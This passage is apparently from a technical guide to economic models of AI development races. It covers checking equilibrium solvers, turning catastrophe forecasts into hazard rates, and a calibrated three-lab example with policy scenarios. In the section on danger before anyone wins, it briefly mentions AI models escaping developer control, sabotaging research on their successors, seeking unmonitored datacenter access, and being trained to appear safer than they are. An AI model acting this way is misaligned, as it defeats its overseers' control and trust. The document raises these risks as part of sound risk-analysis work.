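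With two developers and λ = x³, an equilibrium exists, but the hazard still barely restrains the developers. Each chooses an effort of 1.01, and the probability of catastrophe is 51 percent, compared with 3.7 percent at the joint optimum.

The result depends on losing being as bad as catastrophe, not on the loser receiving nothing. If L = 0 but D = 1, two developers with λ = x² choose an effort of exactly 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe is one third. A modeller who sets both L and D to zero for simplicity therefore assumes away most of the developers' restraint.

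Whether L is close to zero depends on the technology. Tan argues that L is close to zero for artificial general intelligence, because the winner would gain such military and economic dominance that the loser would effectively forfeit its sovereignty. But Tan also assumes a large D, so losing is still far better than catastrophe. For ordinary inventions, Doraszelski points to evidence that patents protect winners imperfectly and that imitators profit too. AI companies that can copy each other's methods within months may be closer to this case than to Tan's, at least while no system gives its owner lasting dominance. In the table, raising L from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 82 to 14 percent.

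### Checking the solver

For most hazard functions, the modeller has to solve the equilibrium conditions by computer. A program can easily return a plausible number that isn't an equilibrium, so the program is worth testing first on cases with known answers.

| Test | Settings | Effort in the race | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | λ = x², r = 0.03, W = 1, D = 0, no cost | 0.173 | 0.173 |
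| Identical interests | The same with two developers and L = 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| No hazard, loser gets nothing | Two developers, cost x²/2, r = 0.05, W = 3/13, L = 0 | 0.1667 | 0.0853 |
| No hazard, equal prizes | The same with L = 3/13 | 0.0726 | 0.1290 |

With one developer (n = 1), both gaps vanish and the two conditions are the same. If the program gives different answers for the race and the joint optimum, it probably uses n where it should use n − 1, or counts the developer as its own rival.

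**Identical interests.** If winners and losers get the same payoff and effort is free, all developers want the same thing, so the joint optimum must also be an equilibrium. If effort in the race rises to its upper limit instead, the program has probably left out the loser's payoff. The test doesn't work when developers pay for their own effort, because each then prefers to leave the expense to others, and the race is slower than the joint optimum, as in the last row.

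**No hazard.** Setting λ and λ′ to zero leaves W − V = c′, the condition for the kind of patent race Lee and Wilde studied. The figures in the last two rows are Doraszelski's. He prints the prize as 0.23, but a program given 0.23 returns 0.1661 in the third row instead of 0.1667. The unrounded prize is evidently 3/13, or about 0.2308, which also gives the three-year average race he reports. If the program matches these figures but gives wrong results once the hazard is restored, the mistake is in the hazard terms. A common mistake is to include the hazard in the payoff but leave λ′ out of the condition for the best effort.

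**Second-order conditions.** The equilibrium condition finds points where the payoff is flat, and these include minimums as well as maximums. A point is a maximum if

λ″(V + D) + c″ > 0

where λ″ and c″ measure how quickly λ′ and c′ rise with effort. A convex hazard passes if V + D is positive and costs don't bend the other way. If the hazard is linear and effort is free, the expression is zero, and the payoff rises or falls all the way along. The best effort is then zero or the maximum possible, and an intermediate answer means at best that the developer is indifferent.

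The payoff is at a minimum if a small change of effort in either direction raises it. Gan found such a minimum after shortening the model's period of AI development from 18 months to 9. The equilibrium condition still held when labs spent half their computing power on research, but a lab whose rivals did so would have gained by cutting its own research almost to zero or raising it to the limit. A point can also be a local maximum without being the best choice, so the safest check is to hold the rivals' efforts fixed and calculate one developer's payoff at many efforts across the whole permitted range.

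**Effort limits.** Programs that solve these models need an upper limit on effort, and in a fierce race the answer may just be that limit. In the two-developer example with L = 0, a limit of 1 gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and a limit of 5 gives 83 percent, so the result depends on the limit the modeller chose. Identical results from different changes to the model are a warning sign. In Gan's model, labs can spend at most 95 percent of their computing power on research, and adding a fourth lab and doubling the importance of a head start both lead to exactly 95 percent research and an 81 percent risk. Modellers can check for this problem by raising the limit and solving again. If the answer moves with the limit, the limit needs its own justification, such as the supply of chips or staff.

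The race may have no equilibrium, or several. If best replies cycle without settling, there may be no symmetric equilibrium. Gan found none among the values tested when safety research was half as productive as in the main case. The modeller can then look for equilibria in which identical developers choose different efforts, but shouldn't report the program's last value as an equilibrium.

Several equilibria are harder to notice, because the program finds one and gives no sign that there are others. Suppose that two developers have a hazard of λ = 0.3x + x², with r = 0.03, W = 1, L = 0, D = 4 and no cost of effort. If neither does any research, neither wants to start, since even a little effort adds more expected loss than expected prize. Doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0. But there is another in which both choose an effort of 0.127 and the probability of catastrophe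 is 30 percent. Each then has a payoff of −0.78, and quitting alone would make it worse, at −1.03, because the rival would carry on. A program that repeats best replies from a starting effort of 0.001 ends at zero, and one that starts from 0.01 climbs to 0.127. (A third equilibrium, at about 0.006, separates the two, and a small push in either direction leads away from it.)

Published models have the same feature. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of hazard, racing at full speed and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria. In *Racing to Ruin*, they find that when the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. If he meant it, solving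 only for the racing equilibrium would leave out an outcome that at least one participant prefers.

The practical check for multiple equilibria is to start the program from many effort levels, low and high, and report every equilibrium it finds. Even then, as Gan notes, testing that no developer wants to deviate confirms that an answer is an equilibrium but doesn't prove that it is the only one.

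## Choosing numbers for the hazard

The worked examples so far used hazards that keep the arithmetic simple. A model of a real race needs better-founded numbers, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. Modellers can instead start from the subjective probabilities that forecasters and researchers have given, mostly for a catastrophe over a long or unstated period. Converting one of these into a hazard rate requires further assumptions.

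### From a quoted probability to a rate

If a race lasts a fixed time T and carries a total probability of catastrophe P, the average hazard rate is

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

A probability of 75 percent over 18 months gives a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or 7.7 percent a month. Dividing 75 by 18 gives 4.2 percent a month, which is too low because it produces a probability of only 53 percent over 18 months.

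| Probability over the race | Cumulative hazard | Monthly rate, race of exactly 18 months | Multiple of a 0.25% discount rate | Monthly rate, memoryless race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 7.7% | 31 | 16.7% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 2.8% | 11 | 3.7% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 1.6% | 6.4 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.59% | 2.3 | 0.62% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.28% | 1.1 | 0.29% |

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, which equals the 3 percent a year in the earlier examples. The hazard works like extra discounting. At 75 percent, it reduces the value of a future prize 31 times as fast as the discount rate does. At 5 percent, the two are about equal, and a developer that cares only about the prize has little reason to give the catastrophe special weight.

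The last column applies if completion dates are random, with an average wait of 18 months when there is no catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then λ/(μ + λ), where μ is the developers' total success rate, so a catastrophe probability of P requires λ = μP/(1 − P). This hardly changes the hazard rate for small probabilities, but it more than doubles the rate for 75 percent, because many memoryless races would end early in success unless the hazard were very high. A modeller who used 7.7 percent a month in a memoryless race would get a 58 percent risk instead of the intended 75 percent.

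The formula gives only an average rate, and the hazard may be far from constant. If three quarters of the danger in the 75 percent case falls in the last 3 months, as Gan assumes, the rate is about 2.3 percent a month for the first 15 months and 35 percent a month after that. The total danger is the same, but a delay near the end matters much more than one near the start. A quoted probability may also be an average over cases where the technology is dangerous and cases where it is harmless, and no single rate can reproduce this shared uncertainty.

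### What the published figures estimate

The figures closest to what a race model needs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Its worked example covers the time between an AI that fully automates coding and an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to around 40 percent. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of the problem. Gan cites another 75 percent estimate, also a judgment rather than a measurement, from Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans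 A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records on other questions, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. That figure combines 11 forecasters' estimates, which ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. Five of the 11 had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks seriously, before joining the group, and the combined estimate for those five was 14 percent.

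*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The survey used three versions of the extinction question, assigned at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The table gives the median answer to each.

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
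| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months | Full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Same stretch of progress | Safety-case regime | About 40% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover | Until 2100 | No catastrophe before advanced AI | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Any existential catastrophe from AI | No limit | General AI exists by 2070 | 38% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | No limit | None | 5% |
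| Grace and colleagues | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | None | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | 5% |

Only the AI Futures Project's figures are for a race of known length. They also show that a monthly cap limits the total risk only if something else limits the number of months. The group suggests that a total risk of 40 percent, with three companies, means roughly 1 percent a month for each. Over 18 months, those rates do produce a total of 42 percent. But the regime is supposed to slow companies down, and the group thinks the United States could accept about a year of delay. If the same progress takes 30 months, a 1 percent cap allows a total risk of about 60 percent, and keeping the total to 40 percent would require a cap of about 0.57 percent.

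The group calls its cap of 1 in 100 per month enormously high, comparing it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The comparison is reasonable, but the two rates use different units of time. A month has about 730 hours, so the cap is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, not the 10 million times you would get by ignoring the units.

The event also needs a date, which is hard to choose for a takeover. The AI Futures Project contrasts an early threshold, such as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own datacenter, with a late one, such as a billion deaths. An early threshold gives a higher hazard because some crises that cross it may still end well, so it would be a mistake to combine that hazard with a loss D that assumes everyone dies.

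Hazard rates based on surveys depend heavily on who answers and how the modeller averages the answers. On the first version of the question, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Spread over 18 months, these give hazards of 0.28 and 0.98 percent a month. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering a slightly reworded version, gave a median between 40 and 60 percent before the event. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI experts. In the same study, answers from members of the public differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question.

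### Why a probability by 2100 doesn't fit an 18-month race

Samotsvety's 25 percent forecast covers 78 years, so it doesn't justify a hazard of 1.6 percent a month, which is its cumulative hazard divided by 18 months. Spread evenly over the 78 years, the hazard would be about 0.03 percent a month, some fifty times less. That figure isn't right either, because the forecasters presumably didn't think the danger was the same in 2023 as in the year when very powerful AI arrives.

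The modeller needs the probability of catastrophe during the race, given that the race happens. Getting there from a long-range forecast takes at least three corrections:

- **The race may not happen.** Samotsvety gave an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. If all the danger depends on it, the risk given its arrival is 25/0.81, or 31 percent.
- **Some of the danger comes outside the race.** If half comes later, for example, the risk during the race falls to about 15 percent.
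- **The race may not be at full speed.** If half of all cases are full-speed races, and these are three times as dangerous as the others, a full-speed race carries a risk of 23 percent.

The answer is close to the original 25 percent only by coincidence, and two of the three corrections are guesses. If a tenth of the danger fell outside the race instead of half, the same steps would give 42 percent.

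Gan uses 25 percent as a lower case and calls it cautious, because a full-speed race should be more dangerous than an average future. That is a fair point, but Gan's model counts only the danger during the race, which is a reason to use a lower number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that catastrophic risks from AI could arise at many stages, including long after the first generally intelligent system. Their list includes misuse of well-behaved AI and a gradual transfer of power to machines, neither of which has to happen before somebody wins. It also includes preventive war, which could happen during the race but isn't an accident at any developer. If a forecast includes the risk of war, the modeller should put that risk in a separate term.

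Samotsvety's 38 percent is closer to what is needed because it is conditional on general AI arriving, though it still has no time limit and covers every kind of existential catastrophe. A better approach is to ask forecasters about the race directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a step toward this, a survey in May and June 2026 in which forecasters assessed many risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. Their answers can be used to estimate how much of the risk comes from rapid near-term progress. For a race model, the ideal question would also fix the number of developers and the length of the race.

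### Evidence of danger before anyone wins

All of these rates assume that the hazard exists during the race, and there is some evidence for this. An AI model used only inside the company could still escape its developer's control or sabotage research on its successors. The AI Futures Project thinks that companies might need plans for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to their datacenter. If the danger can begin before release, it would be a mistake to start the hazard on the release date.

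According to the AI Futures Project, many companies have started to share information about this danger with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. Relevant information includes how a company divides its computing power, whether it trained its models to appear safer than they are, and what safety incidents it has had. Some incidents are already public. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security leaders, mentions recent cybersecurity incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models".

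These incidents suggest that λ isn't zero before somebody wins, but they don't give its value. METR's report makes no quantitative risk estimates, as the AI Futures Project notes. Estimating λ would require a count of incidents, the number of developer-months in which they could have happened, and the probability that such an incident grows into a catastrophe. Nobody knows that probability, and IST's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed method even for evaluating loss of control.

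The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help much either. Suppose five developers have each run advanced systems for three years, which makes 180 developer-months. If each had a hazard of 1.7 percent a month, the chance of no catastrophe would be e^(−3), or 5 percent, so the record is fairly strong evidence against hazards above that level. At 1 percent a month the chance would be 17 percent, so the record can't rule out a hazard equal to the AI Futures Project's cap. The record also comes from weaker systems than those the race is about.

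### Accidents per laboratory-year

Research on potential pandemic pathogens, such as flu viruses altered to spread more easily, offers better data. Laboratories have worked with dangerous microbes for decades, and some have kept records of infections among their staff. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used these records to estimate a hazard per laboratory-year in two steps:

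1. US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported 4 infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work with the most tightly regulated microbes. This is a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.
2. They put the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak of an easily transmissible flu virus at between 5 and 60 percent.

Multiplying the two gives a hazard of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work by one laboratory. A summed-hazard model needs a rate in this form. Three laboratories working for ten years make 30 laboratory-years, so the total risk is between 0.3 and 3 percent.

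Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated the calculation with different records, which showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work by one person. This gives 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, that is 0.5 to 6 percent a year, about fifty times the first estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on which records are used and on whether exposure is measured by laboratory or by worker.

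Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, disagreed by a much larger factor. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that infections in ordinary laboratories were a poor guide to the risk in his laboratory, which had additional containment and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in about 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than any in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

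Part of the gap exists because Fouchier's figure is for one unusually careful laboratory, while the other side's is for an average one. In a summed-hazard model the average matters more, because the careless laboratories produce most of the total. If nine laboratories have no hazard and the tenth has 0.1 percent a year, the total is still 0.1 percent a year.

A figure as low as Fouchier's is hard to believe even for one laboratory. Such figures come from multiplying the failure rates of several precautions, which is correct only if they fail independently. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out samples of a fairly mild bird flu virus contaminated with the much deadlier H5N1. A mistake like that can defeat several precautions at once, because people don't know what they are handling. The calculation itself may also be wrong.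 Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true hazard is 0.01 percent a year adds one expected pandemic per 10 million years, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. A modeller should be suspicious of any hazard much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

If experts who can count infections and laboratories still disagree by a factor of millions, stating a hazard for AI to two significant figures is false precision. The second digit is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it shouldn't affect any conclusion.

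### Dividing the total among developers

Most quoted figures for AI are for the world as a whole, but the equilibrium condition uses each developer's own hazard. Gan divides the total equally among developers, which is the simplest choice. This is reasonable if the developers are similar, or if nothing is known about how they differ.

Computing power is a natural alternative because a developer with more of it can run more systems and more experiments, but how the developer uses it also matters. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave even a very large company little for developing stronger systems. It makes sense to divide state hazard among developers according to the computing power that runs dangerous systems, and step hazard according to gains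 in capability.

Dividing the hazard by capability gives more of it to the more advanced developers. The extreme case is frontier hazard, where the leader is responsible for all of it. The table shows the effect for a total risk of 75 percent and three developers with 60, 25 and 15 percent of the computing power. The largest developer is also the most advanced, and the length of the race stays the same.

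| How the total is divided | Risk if the largest developer halves its hazard | Risk if the smallest halves its hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 69% | 69% |
| By computing power | 62% | 72% |
| All to the most advanced | 50% | 75% |

Every row has the same total risk before any change, so evidence about the total can't show which row is right. Any conclusion about what one developer's restraint would achieve depends heavily on the choice of row. None of the three methods accounts for differences in how careful developers are, which may be larger than differences in their size. If outside assessors ever publish estimates for each company, those would be better than any formula.

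### Believed hazard and the range to report

Developers act on what they believe the hazard to be, but the outcome depends on the true hazard, so a model may need a number for each. In the earlier example with two developers, λ = x² and L = 0.5, each chose an effort of 0.554 and the risk was 35.7 percent. If both believe the hazard is half its true size, they choose an effort of 1.06 and think the risk is 35 percent, when it is 51 percent. The opinions of people who run AI companies are therefore more relevant for predicting behaviour than the best available forecast, even if those opinions are wrong.

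A sensible range for the true risk in an 18-month AI race is at least 5 to 75 percent, or a hazard rate of 0.28 to 7.7 percent a month. The highest monthly rate is 27 times the lowest, and people who trust the superforecasters would extend the range lower. Results at both ends of the range are more informative than results at a midpoint that perhaps nobody believes. Reporting the risk level at which a conclusion changes is even more useful.

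Suppose an agreement would delay the technology by a year and reduce the cumulative hazard H by 30 percent. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the delay reduces the prize's present value by about 3 percent. With D = 0, the agreement is worthwhile for the developers if 0.3 × H exceeds 0.03, or H exceeds 0.1, which is a risk of 9.5 percent. Developers who believed the survey median of 5 percent would reject the agreement, while those who believed 10 percent would narrowly accept it. They would accept it at any risk between 25 and 75 percent, so the exact number within that range doesn't affect the decision.

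## A calibrated example with three AI labs

An agreement to delay is worthwhile for developers when the hazard it removes outweighs what they lose by waiting. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan builds a complete race model on this comparison, made one month at a time. Three AI labs race through the "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates coding and one that surpasses top human experts in every field. The example uses every modelling step so far, so it shows how much a headline result can depend on each.

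### What each lab chooses and gains

Each lab chooses the share x of its computing power that goes to capability research and keeps it constant for the whole takeoff. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Gan assumes that racing labs choose x = 50 percent and finish in 18 months.

A lower share delays completion by less than one might expect. The pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used, and each lab's total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff lasts

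T(x) = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83 √(0.5/x)) months

Cutting the research share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 22.1 months. Even a share of 0.06 percent lengthens it only to 69 months. By then the lab has about 2,900 times its starting computing power, so 0.06 percent of the new total is over three times as much as 50 percent of the starting amount.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth L, and one lab also wins a prize that raises its total to W. Gan sets W = 4L, so the prize is half of what the three labs are worth together. Lab i wins it with probability

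pᵢ = e^(−κTᵢ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

where κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

The payoff multiplies survival, discounting and the expected stake:

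e^(−H) × e^(−rTᵢ) × [L + pᵢ(W − L)]

The total H is the average hazard, [H(x₁) + H(x₂) + H(x₃)]/3, where H(x) is the cumulative hazard of a lone lab with research share x. H(x) combines state and step hazard, both of which fall as safety knowledge grows. Gan sets the scale of H(x) so that three labs at 50 percent research face a 75 percent risk, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. A lab loses only its stake in a catastrophe, so D = 0.

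### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as the hazard saved by one more month of delay. Let Q(x) stand for it. If τ is the number of months saved per unit of extra research share, then

Q(x) = H′(x)/τ

At 50 percent research, one more percentage point brings completion forward by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to H, so Q is 8.3 percent a month. Q is the net effect of a month of delay, which removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard because the lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but adds 2.6 points because the lab is exposed to its own systems for longer. (The difference is not exactly 8.3 because of rounding.) If all three labs took one more month, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

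Each extra month of delay removes less hazard as the labs slow down, since less is left to remove. If they all delay completion by 12 months, the risk falls to 47 percent, and cumulative hazard falls by an average of 6.3 percent a month. Stretching the takeoff further, from 30 to 69 months, reduces cumulative hazard by an average of only 1.5 percent a month.

### Three hurdles for one more month

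A lab or group of labs should keep slowing down until the benefit of another month of delay has fallen to the level of the loss it causes. Gan calls this loss the hurdle, and its size depends on who decides and what they count as a loss.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Their relative positions don't change, so their chances of winning the prize don't either. The only downside is that everyone receives their stake a month later, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25 percent a month. This hurdle gives the joint optimum among plans in which all labs choose the same share.

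Now suppose the labs decide separately, but the prize goes to the winner of a lottery that ignores speed. A lab still loses r by waiting a month. But when one of n labs waits, the total hazard falls by only Q/n, because each lab contributes one nth of it. The lab waits if Q/n is at least r, so its hurdle is nr, or 0.75 percent with three labs.

When the prize rewards speed, a lab that waits also falls behind. One month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ(1/n)(1 − 1/n), which is 1.7 percentage points here. The prize is worth 3L, so the lab loses 0.05L from an expected stake of 2L, or 2.5 percent. Adding the 0.25 percent for discounting, a month costs the lab 2.75 percent of its payoff, and Q has to be three times that before the lab will wait. In general the racing hurdle is

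nr + κ(n − 1)π, where π = (W − L)/[W + (n − 1)L]

The prize's share of the labs' combined value, π, is 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The difference between the two hurdles is the sum of the hazard externality, (n − 1)r, and business stealing (which Gan also calls the contest), κ(n − 1)π.

The table also includes a case in which labs still compete for the prize, but each counts the full hazard from its own research. The takeoff length for this case comes from the formula above.

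| Case | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest without hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality without contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Moving from racing to a common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, a reduction of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of this reduction depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the whole reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for 39 percent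 of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much hazard reduction to offset any loss from delay, including the loss from falling behind in the contest. With either force alone, the labs therefore still move fairly slowly.

Comparing the hurdles avoids this problem. The contest multiplies the hurdle by 11 and the hazard externality multiplies it by 3, whether or not the other is present. These two factors are a better summary than any single percentage, although they describe incentives and not the resulting risk.

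The contest matters less if the technology is safer. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent and adjusts κ so that the labs still choose 50 percent research. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and the risk under a common rule falls to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest first now closes 69 percent of the gap, removing it second closes 20 percent, and the average is 44 percent. The contest multiplies the hurdle by only 2.3, so the hazard externality now has the larger effect.

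Part of this change comes from adjusting κ, which falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. At the lower value, a year's head start would raise a lab's chance of winning only from 33 to 36 percent. There is no obvious reason why safer technology should make a head start worth so much less. If κ stayed at 0.075, the same formulas imply that labs would race at the maximum research share of 95 percent, with a risk of about 29 percent. Removing the contest first would then close roughly three quarters of the gap.

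### One lab slows down

If Lab 1 alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Milder restraint by Lab 1 alone achieves about the same fraction of the reduction from a common rule. If Lab 1 cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs do so.

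Much of this result follows from dividing the hazard equally among the labs. Lab 1 can remove at most its own third, which would bring the risk down to 61 percent if its rivals didn't respond. Their response accounts for the remaining 4 points. With Lab 1 out of contention, each rival has about an even chance of winning the prize and a larger expected stake, so a given gain in its chances is worth proportionally less, and its hurdle falls to about 7.5 percent a month.

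Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too if (W − L)/L is greater than n(n − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the value in the calibration, so if the prize were smaller, rivals would offset part of a small slowdown.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't last either. At the common rule's share, a month is worth 0.25 percent, far below what a racing lab demands, so each lab would gain by secretly speeding up.

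A binding agreement may also conflict with competition law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit in which subscribers accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, but that policy is much weaker in Gan's model.

### More safety research

Gan also raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety, taking it from customers. Racing labs respond by doing more capability research:

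| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, the labs use all their remaining computing power for capability research and leave none for customers. They speed up because each further month of delay removes less hazard when safety is greater.

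A separate run makes safety research 25 percent more productive without changing its share. If the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Estimates that hold the labs' speed constant therefore overstate the benefit of safety work.

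### Publishing every finding

In another run, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form, every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. The labs then advance together, at a pace that depends on their average research share.

This removes both reasons for excessive speed. No lab can get ahead, so speed gives no advantage in the contest. When one lab does more research, the shared frontier advances one third as much as it would if all three did, so the effects on the total hazard and on the lab's own waiting time are also one third as large. These fractions cancel, and the lab compares Q with r, as it would under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent.

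The AI Futures Project uses a related argument for requiring labs to publish the work done with computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost but have to share the benefits with its competitors. This argument holds even if the company doesn't care about catastrophe. In Gan's model, research has no cost of its own, so publication slows the labs only because they fear losing their stakes.

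Publication would be less effective in practice. Gan points out that a delay before release restores part of the head start, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. The last problem seems the most serious because publication could let new developers join the race, and the calculation includes only the original three.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory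 requirements. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Each lab still chooses its research share, so in Gan's model the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month and the race doesn't slow. The text mentions that the four layers could become law. That would make them compulsory, but labs would still set their own speed.

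The accord can still reduce risk by making the labs' work safer. Gan uses the runs with more safety research to bound this effect, but doesn't model the audits. Suppose the audits halved the hazard at every research share. If the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent. With κ unchanged, however, they would speed up to the 95 percent limit and the risk would fall only to 57 percent, a substantial reduction, but less than the accord's supporters might calculate.

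Gan's conclusion about speed may be a little too strong. Under the accord, companies are supposed to fix the problems auditors find, and a serious problem could delay a training run for months. The model leaves out such delays, though it suggests that labs under competitive pressure would want to keep them short.

### How much depends on the fit

Gan's calibration assumes the 50 percent research share rather than deriving it from evidence about the prize or the market. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, and Gan chooses κ so that the racing hurdle matches it. Discounting and the hazard externality contribute only 0.75 percentage points, so the contest has to contribute the other 7.5. As Gan acknowledges, the contest therefore makes up 94 percent of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle mostly because of the assumed speed. The model shows what the contest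 would have to be like to explain such a fast race, but it doesn't show that the contest is like that.

The results are sensitive to κ, so independent evidence about it would be valuable. If κ is halved, the labs choose 8 percent research and the risk is 49 percent. The size of the prize matters as much, because the fit determines only the product κπ. Reducing the prize from half to a quarter of the labs' combined value, with κ unchanged, also gives a risk of 49 percent.

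For some inputs, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium:

- **Takeoffs shorter than about 13 months.** The same danger falls within fewer months, so a delay adds more exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the exposure cost at 50 percent research is 6.4 percent a month instead of 2.6.
- **A full-speed risk below about 11.8 percent.** At a risk of 10 percent, the value of a month at 50 percent research is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle without a contest. Labs would go faster than the calibration assumes even if speed earned them no prize.
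- **Slow safety learning.** Gan fits the productivity of safety research to a target of 40 percent risk after a one-year pause. The fit fails if that target is above about 49 percent.
- **Mostly state hazard.** If more than about 79 percent of the full-speed hazard comes from running existing systems, the fit fails as well.

Labs can still race when the fit fails. If κ keeps its original value, labs race at the 95 percent limit when they face a 9-month takeoff. The following table shows the contest's share of the gap in each case.

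| Case | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule | Contest's share, removed first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calibration | 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 65% |
| 36-month takeoff, κ refitted | 75% | 3.8% | 92% | 69% |
| 9-month takeoff, κ unchanged | 77% | 9.8% | 91% | 66% |
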